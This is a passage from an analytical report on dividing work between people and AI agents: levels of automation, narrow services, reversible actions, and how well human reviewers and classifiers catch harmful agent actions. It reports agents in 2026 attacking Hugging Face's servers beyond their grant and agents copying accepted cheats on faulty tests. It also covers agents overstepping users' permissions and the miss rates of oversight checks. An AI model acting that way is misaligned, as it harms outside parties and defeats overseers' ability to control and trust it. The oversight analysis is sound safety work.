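The record makes the models look more dangerous than they are in everyday use, because for these tests the developers switched off safeguards against hacking that are in place for customers, and then asked the models to hack. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it rechecked.

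The failures still matter for containment. A developer has to learn what a new model can do before deciding how to release it, and safeguards that block hacking would hide how well it can hack. The test sandbox therefore has to contain the company's most capable model with the fewest other safeguards in place, before anyone knows how capable it is.

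## Ways to divide work between people and AI

A developer testing how well a model can hack has to let it try, but a company using an agent for ordinary work can choose how much of the job to hand over and in what form.

### Stages and levels of automation

Fitts's 1951 list assigned whole functions to either people or machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead splits a function into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. For the payments agent, these are reading the invoices, matching them with orders and deliveries, choosing which to pay and sending the money.

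The degrees come from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person objects within a limited time. At level 10 it decides and acts alone. A payments system could be close to level 10 for reading invoices but at level 4 for deciding which to pay.

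A designer choosing a level of automation first considers its effect on the people involved, such as their workload and their awareness of the situation, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious an error would be. The people come first because automation, in the paper's words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A finance officer who used to pay invoices and now checks a list has a different job, which may be harder to do well.

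A more recent scale describes agents by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that a user asks to research the economic impact of generative AI. The user can have any of five roles:

1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarizing a report.
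2. Collaborator: they agree on a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can comment on the work but not edit it directly.
4. Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for an action on an agreed list.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

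Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. They also distinguish it from "agency", which in their usage depends on the tools an agent has. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. Containment mostly reduces agency, and task division mostly reduces autonomy, so a company can adjust one without the other.

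They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or surroundings. To find an agent's level, testers would measure the least human help it needs to pass a set of tasks. But a single level for a whole agent is cruder than the four-stage model, because the payments company may be content to observe while the agent reads invoices, yet insist on operating the bank-details file itself.

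Few people defend the observer role for real-world work. Feng and colleagues think it might be justified in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, where the agent's actions have no outside effects. OpenAI's training runs in 2026 had roughly that arrangement, but the environment turned out not to be closed.

### A person acts on the AI's proposals

In the simplest redesign, the AI receives records and recommends an action, and a person carries it out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for deciding what agents may do, distinguishes this from approval. At its level A1, an agent may analyze and propose but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2, the agent acts once a person has approved. The two look similar in normal use, but a flaw in the approval check could let an A2 payments agent send money without approval, while an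 A1 agent has no means of sending it.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people often give up little by making the final decision themselves, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The exceptions are tasks such as missile defense and high-speed trading, where a person is too slow. Strategic choices usually leave time to think, and people can approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses.

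A proposal can still manipulate the person who reads it. To address this, Drexler proposes changing what developers reward when they train the adviser. Suppose a recommendation would save a company $10,000 if a manager followed it. Honest wording persuades the manager 50% of the time, and exaggerated wording 90% of the time. If training rewards the savings that actually result, the average reward is 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 for the exaggerated version and $5,000 for the honest one. If training instead rewards the expected savings assuming the manager follows the advice, the reward is $10,000 for both, so exaggerating has no advantage. Drexler concedes that competition between developers may still favor advice that people like to hear.

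### People keep irreversible actions

A company can give an AI agent more of the work than this and still keep the dangerous steps for people. The agent receives the whole job but has no permission to take any step that people couldn't later correct. It completes the other steps and returns a prepared request for each one it isn't allowed to take.

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent told to ask before taking any consequential action may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential, so it is safer for the company to list those actions and enforce the list through permissions.

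When the company writes the list, it has to classify each action by what it makes possible as well as by what it does. Changing a supplier's bank details belongs on the list because, although a clerk can change them back in a minute, every payment made in the meantime goes to the wrong account. An email to a supplier belongs there too if it might contain confidential prices, because nobody can make the recipient forget them.

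### Narrow services

Drexler would go further and avoid building a general agent for the job. In his model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a task limited in scope and time. A service receives what it needs for that task, returns a defined product and stops. It can't carry a goal over to the next task. Drexler also expects developers to train such systems for efficiency, which discourages activity outside the task.

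An AI system with a narrow job can still have broad knowledge. A good translation system has to know something about chemistry, sport and history, but it only translates text from one language into another. Limiting a system's job in this way gives up much less usefulness than STEM AI, the proposal to keep a system ignorant of people.

Researchers have worried that an AI given a very broad goal, such as curing cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody has to give that task to any one system. Separate systems could propose experiments, run them, model the biology and criticize each other's proposals. People would control the spending, the trials on living subjects and the treatment of patients, as law and professional rules already require for much of this work.

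Developers have since mostly chosen instead to use one general language model for many services, giving each copy its own instructions and tools. As with the payments agent, this keeps the services separate only if permissions enforce the division.

### An AI that only predicts and explains

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. It receives observations and a question, and returns a probability with an explanation. One part generates theories that could explain the observations, and another uses those theories to answer the question. Both parts include estimates of uncertainty in their output. The system can't send, buy or change anything, and its developers would train it to describe the world, not to achieve any particular outcome.

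Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to guard against harmful actions by other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would cause harm, and a gate blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In the payments office, it could estimate the chance that a letter reporting new bank details is forged. People would still have to choose the threshold, and they might accept a 2% chance of forgery for a $50 bill but not for a $50,000 one.

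The weakness of this design is that anybody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and connecting the answer to a program that carries it out. Whoever runs a Scientist AI therefore has to control what its output can reach, which is a containment problem.

### Never combining three properties

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, wants developers to build "Tool AI", which has high levels of at most two of these traits. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

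The inputs and outputs of such a tool depend on which property the developer leaves out. A capable general model without autonomy gives advice only when asked. A capable autonomous system without generality might match invoices all night but be unable to attack a package server. Unlike most of the other redesigns, which restrict what a system is allowed to do, leaving out generality limits its abilities, so this approach doesn't depend on a boundary holding.

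A company that buys an agent usually can't make this choice, because the model is already general. It can only reduce the agent's autonomy, and that may not reduce the risk much. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks to approve. It carries about the same risk as one that needs no click. Aguirre's limit would therefore have to apply to the companies that train the models.

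### Actions that people can undo

The last redesign lets the agent act but delays when its actions become final. The agent works on a copy, a draft or a queue, and returns a pending change. People can inspect and cancel this change, and the agent can no longer make it permanent. Software developers already work like this when they keep every earlier version of a file.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Suppose staff have a 30% chance each day of spotting a bad payment while it waits. The chance that they spot it within d days is 1 − 0.7ᵈ, which is 51% for a two-day hold and 83% for a five-day one. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI took 12 days to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took months to find its misconfigured tests. No practical hold would have lasted that long, and a hold would do nothing for data that had already leaked.

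### The payments job after the redesign

The company can use most of these ideas together, because different steps call for different ones.

| Step | Before | After | What the AI can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | The agent reads all the email | A reading service gets one invoice at a time and returns the supplier number, amount and date | Contact anyone, or remember earlier invoices |
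| Matching | The agent checks invoices against orders and deliveries | A matching service with read-only access lists discrepancies | Alter the records it checks |
| Changing bank details | The agent enters what the supplier's letter says | A clerk phones the number on file and enters the change; an AI may estimate the chance of forgery | Change where money goes |
| Choosing payments | The agent decides | A drafting service proposes a list and a finance officer releases it | Release money |
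| Sending payments | The agent pays at once | The payment service pays after a two-day hold, and finance staff can cancel until then | Make a payment final |
| Answering queries | The agent writes and sends replies | The AI drafts replies and a clerk sends them | Write to outsiders unseen |

In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the company has almost fully automated gathering and analysis, moved decisions back to level 4 and left the mechanical part of carrying them out to software. An instruction hidden in an invoice can still corrupt the amount the reading service reports, but the matching service should then detect that the amount doesn't match the purchase order. A forged delivery record would still defeat this check.

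The new arrangement takes staff time. With 20,000 invoices a year, the officer sees about 80 per working day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the matching service flags one invoice in 20 and the officer checks only those, the work drops to 8 minutes a day, but the company then depends on the matching service for the other 76. The two-day hold adds relatively little delay, since suppliers commonly wait weeks for payment already.

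### How separate services fail together

The redesigned job relies on one AI service to catch another's mistakes, which works best if the two fail for different reasons. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can instead pick up misconduct from each other. Across the 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

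Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Some agents cheated without an earlier example to follow. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated. In teams that also had an empty record but whose instructions didn't include that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

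Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to cheat, since it contains working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labeled the cheat, but 82% did when it had already been accepted.

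Suppose, for illustration, that these rates applied to a drafting service and a checking service. If each misbehaved independently 7% of the time, both would misbehave in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5% of cases. If the same checker could see that the drafter's shortcut had been accepted, and then misbehaved 94% of the time, both would misbehave in 0.07 × 0.94, or about 6.6% of cases, which is 13 times as often without any change to either service.

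Drexler had concluded that designers could easily prevent AI systems from joining forces against their users. He argued that collusion is fragile if the systems are numerous and different from each other, can't see most of each other's actions, and start each problem without memory. Vaid's teams worked under nearly the opposite conditions, since most experiments used copies of a single model and the agents could read one another's work from earlier rounds. The results therefore don't refute Drexler, but they show that seeing a teammate's code was enough to make agents fail together, without any conspiracy.

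Some of the findings support Drexler's remedies. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when the same conversation continued. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and 32% for agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is a reason to use a different model for checking, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

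Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the cheating rates may not apply to invoices. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. As an easy precaution, the payments company can still keep each service from seeing which of the others' shortcuts got through.

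### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for controlling AI through the organisation of work. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. For example, modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge.

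Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capability will probably keep growing without limit. But people would lose control of a capable system only if it acquired a great deal of power and then used it against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent a system from accumulating that much power, so they would concentrate on limiting it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent this, so they concentrate on giving the system good aims.

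They think this is feasible because AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They expect few real tasks in which human limits matter so much that AI far outperforms people who use it, as it does in chess. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part with a narrow tool and leave people in control of the whole system.

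The essay rejects two popular methods of control as general solutions. If a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person starts approving without looking, or a competitor with a less safe system wins the business. Relying on alignment alone fails because harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender works in marketing or is stealing passwords. To judge, it would need wide access to private data, which would violate the principle of least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about deliberate misuse, but it also applies to the exercise in which Claude sent out credentials for an employee who had been deceived.

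The essay lists many other methods between those extremes. Organisations can audit a system before and during its use, and monitor it so that people step in only when something looks wrong. Circuit breakers can stop the system automatically at a set threshold, and fail-safes can return it to a safe state. The system can refer uncertain or risky decisions to a person, and designers can make its changes reversible. The list also includes least privilege and formal verification, so the essay supports combining task division with containment.

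As a result, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of all work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers who once made things by hand now largely monitor and program machines. Another growing part would be specifying exactly what the AI should do, which takes a lot of effort, as it does when hiring an outside firm to write software. People would work at the points where one AI system's task ends and another's begins. Companies will be tempted to remove those points and let AI do the whole job, which would make it harder to see what is happening. The essay predicts that market forces will mostly discourage them from doing so.

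### How the argument has held up

Some critics deny that people can keep capability separate from power. Bostrom's objection to capability control applies here too. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also dispute the claims that human ability is close to a ceiling and that control without alignment would be enough.

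The incidents of 2026 support much of the essay's advice but weaken one of its predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early and its developer would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did fail early, during training and testing, but they harmed Hugging Face at that stage, when they took power over its servers that nobody had granted them. Separate logins, tighter permissions and an automatic stop, all methods of the kind the essay recommends, would have removed much of what the agents relied on.

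The essay also makes two predictions that experiments can test. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still beat the best language model on its benchmark, but that models would catch up in about a year if the trend continued. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is weak evidence about whether people are still ahead.

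The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI outperformed debaters and fundraisers, but these results don't strictly contradict the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they would discount such results because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and often give to charity willingly. Their reasoning looks weaker, however, because they had named persuasion as a field in which people were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve.

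They had also allowed for small human weaknesses, such as limited patience in the case of persuasion. Since limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, patience may explain much of that lead. But if the drafting service can answer an officer's every doubt about a payment immediately and at length, the officer still faces the advantage that the experiment removed.

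## How well people perform the checks assigned to them

A programmer who allows or refuses a coding agent's commands does much the same job as the finance officer who releases payments. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the agent's requests. Anthropic added the process sandbox, which cut the number of requests by 84%, and then built "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place. The classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had allowed.

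The 83% comes from a small sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier reviewed 52 overeager actions from real sessions and missed about nine. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

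### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users did. A reviewer who approves 93% refuses 70 requests in every 1,000, at least 69 of them harmless, and might still approve the harmful one. We can't tell whether people are paying attention without knowing which requests they should have refused.

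Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They evidently read the plans, though they probably reject many of them mainly to get better software rather than for safety. Many users also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about terminal commands.

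Experienced users supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

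Interrupting Claude when needed is a reasonable way to supervise it, but the recorded interruptions don't show that this prevents harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting also can't stop an action that finishes in a second. It suits work that people can correct afterwards, which seems to be most of what agents do. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its developer interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A company could require approval only for irreversible actions.

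### A test with planted commands

Anthropic has since directly tested how much attention people pay to permission requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

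Adding a person's check to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, but would have refused about 16 if the two checks failed independently. Six is a small number, but the shortfall suggests that some commands look harmless to both people and the classifier, which is a mild common-cause failure.

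The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favors. Its evidence from real use shows a smaller gap. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

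The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people review those changes far more carefully than the testers did. In the payments example without containment, an officer who caught 13.6% of bad payments instead of 90% would raise the company's expected loss from $100,000 to about $864,000 a year.

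### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias partly explains why people miss errors when they check a machine's work. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A high volume of work makes this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers get tired, approve by reflex and eventually stop following the work. This can go on unnoticed long before they miss a serious failure.

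*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), drawing mainly on experience in industrial plants, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual, but skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level smoothly, with few adjustments, but one who has spent months watching a machine do it will overshoot and may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake.

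It is also hard to learn the current situation quickly. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants of the day depended on people who had learned the work by doing it, and that later generations wouldn't have their skills.

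The same could happen in the payments office. The first officer to check the agent's lists has probably paid invoices for years and knows which supplier always bills late and which one never changes its bank. A successor who has only checked lists won't know these things, and perhaps nobody will notice until a forged letter arrives.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, stating that "Oversight degrades the overseer." Some direct evidence for this comes from outside computing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors in Poland before and after their clinics began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors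 at random, so something else may also have changed.

Monitoring fails even when the person has the skill. Bainbridge cited experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm has to monitor the display instead, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

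Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. The finance officer could process a batch of invoices from scratch every week without seeing the agent's results. That would maintain the officer's skill, and comparing the two sets of results would give the company an independent estimate of the agent's error rate.

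Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) support this advice with an experiment on coding agents, *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people Python tasks and an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident in the work.

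Most of them had done some checking, but they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. An approval gate that records only whether somebody looked would have counted these as proper reviews. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described paying attention again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

### Do people and AI do better together?

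Companies often keep a person in an AI-assisted process because they expect the person and the AI to make better decisions together than either could alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) summarizes their findings as showing that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

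Later experiments found similar results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and their own accuracy averaged 66%.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) works out which decisions a company should automate and which it should give to people. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability x that it was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 0.7 were true.

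If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Write V(x) for the chance that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The company should automate when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise ask a person. At x = 0.5 the AI is guessing and is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had simply accepted the AI's answer.

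Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 people and then tested several ways of dividing the work on a new group.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, who see its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's estimates for their share added almost no further benefit, since an estimate near 0.5 gives a person little information.

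The participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's answer expressed certainty than when it gave a probability of 0.5.

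The fact-checkers gave the machine too little weight, whereas users of Claude Code seem to give it too much. This may be because a fact-checker forms an opinion of the statement and sticks to it, while a programmer halfway through a project may have no opinion about a particular command and so has only the agent's request to go on. The payments officer could be in either position, depending on whether they look at the invoice before or after seeing the agent's recommendation.

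People add less when the AI is more accurate. In the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements, and having people make every decision with its help would lower that to 83.0%. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but the benefit of involving them would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers audited came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

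These predictions come from the earlier participants' behavior and cover one simple kind of task. But if they hold more widely, the improvement people make to decisions is becoming a weaker reason to keep them in the process.

People would still have to measure how good the AI is. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes setting a limit on errors among the answers an AI releases, automating as much as possible within that limit and sending the rest to experts. The experts first have to grade some of the AI's work, and the paper proves a lower bound on how much effort this takes. In a simple case, to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per answer.

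### Accuracy and safety

The experiments on joint performance count every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a company far more than others. Suppose the AI alone handles 20,000 invoices a year and makes 100 mistakes. Ninety-eight are trivial and cost $20 each to put right, and two are frauds that cost $25,000 each, so the mistakes cost $51,960 in total. Now suppose an officer reviews the payments, stops one of the frauds and wrongly holds up 150 good invoices, which cost $20 each to sort out. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 249 and accuracy falls from 99.5% to 98.8%, but the total cost of the mistakes falls to $29,960.

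A person can therefore make a system less accurate and still make it safer. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows for this, since a designer can replace accuracy with another measure of success, such as avoided losses. That change may make a quite different division of work best. The company might send every large payment to a person even when the AI is 99% confident, because the occasional mistake would be so expensive.

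This argument depends on the person stopping the rare disaster. The planted commands tested whether people would, and most of the testers approved theirs. The rarity of harmful requests is probably part of the reason, as in Bainbridge's vigilance experiments, because a person who has seen 500 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect another. A company that relies on an officer to prevent disasters has to design the job so that the officer can still recognize one.

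### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Reading all 10,000 at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, so the company needs seven people working full eight-hour days. If they catch 60% of the harmful actions, four get through each day.

Now suppose an automatic filter picks out the 200 most suspicious actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and the rest go ahead. One person can spend two minutes on each of the 200 and finish in 6 hours and 40 minutes. With more time for each, that person catches 90% of the eight, or about seven. Including the two the filter missed, about three harmful actions get through, which is slightly better than the result with seven reviewers.

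The filter also makes it easier for the reviewer to stay attentive, because one in 25 of the reviewed actions is harmful, rather than one in 1,000. But most of the improvement depends on the reviewer using the extra time well. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, the reviewer would stop about five harmful actions, one fewer than seven people reading everything would stop. If the rate were 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, the reviewer would stop about one of the ten with or without the filter.

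The company could also block all 200 suspicious actions without reviewing them. That would stop all eight harmful ones, more than the reviewer stopped, but it would also block 192 harmless actions that people presumably wanted done. If the company blocks suspicious actions by default, the reviewer's job is to release the harmless ones, and releasing a harmful one by mistake lets harm through. OpenAI's staff made this kind of mistake on June 27, when they let a test continue after an alert.

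Auto mode avoids most of the reviewing by returning blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. This works because the classifier rarely blocks harmless actions. A quick first check flags actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. The first check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would be about 850 a day in the example. Adding the second check reduced the rate to 0.4%, or about 40 a day, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

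The filter also passes two harmful actions each day, which nobody reviews. If people checked a random 100 of the 9,800 actions it passes each day, they would have only a 2% daily chance of including either harmful one. Over 250 working days, they would find about five harmful actions. That is enough to estimate roughly how much the filter misses, but far too slow to prevent harm.

Planting known cases gives quicker results. The company could add a few fake bad invoices to the officer's list each week and count how many the officer stops, with a safeguard to ensure none are paid. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends the general approach of measuring oversight quality by observing behavior. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures makes operators distrust it. But a little more distrust may be useful when an agent almost never fails, and the company can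 tell staff that some invoices are tests.

### Work that the checker does not understand

More time and attention help only if the person can recognize a mistake. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in installing an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then asking the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the machine weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only in a general way whether the result looks acceptable.

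Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods would work better. A company could require this of an agent, for example by having it choose suppliers using a short list of written rules. The company would then lose some of the ability it is paying for, and it would lose more as the agent improves.

When an agent explains its work, a checker who can't follow the work can't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the auto mode classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse when they were included. A finance officer can likewise check a payment against the invoice, the order and the delivery record without reading the agent's case for paying. But an executive judging an agent's ten-year investment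 strategy needs the explanation, because there may be little else the executive can assess.

Mathematics has an unusually good solution, which is to have a computer check the proof. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, expert reviewers found a serious gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. Few people could have done that review. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Its article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under a single researcher.

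As with the agents' proofs about operating systems, a program checked every step, so the researcher didn't have to. The program applies the same fixed rules whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a careless agent or an agent trying to deceive. Checking this proof takes no insight, even though finding it took a great deal. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the agents couldn't tamper with the checker. Confirming the statement's meaning is easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement is one line about whole numbers.

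Very little other work comes with such a statement, and a program's specification may be much longer. Ordinary software tests are much weaker than proofs because they try only some of the possible cases. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the silent defects that participants missed had passed such tests.

Some other work is also much easier to check than to do. An officer can confirm that an invoice matches an order without knowing how the agent found the invoice among thousands. A company can sometimes ask the agent for results in a form that is easy to check, such as a list of payments with the matching document attached to each.

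The only real test of a business strategy or the design of a new institution may be what happens over several years. Until then, people can judge the agent by its record on other work, but routine successes are little evidence of how it will do on a new kind of task. They can also try the plan on a small scale and stop if it goes badly, which limits the damage while they learn whether the agent was right.

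## Costs and pressures that weaken each approach

Small trials, attentive reviewers and narrow boundaries cost money every day, but the failure they guard against may never happen. After a year without an incident, a company knows how much it spent on these safeguards but can only estimate the losses they prevented.

### What boundaries and people cost

A boundary usually slows an agent only slightly, but the functions it removes can be a bigger loss. The payments agent can't download an invoice from a new supplier's website until somebody adds the address to the filter's list. Until then, the invoice goes unprocessed unless an employee downloads it by hand.

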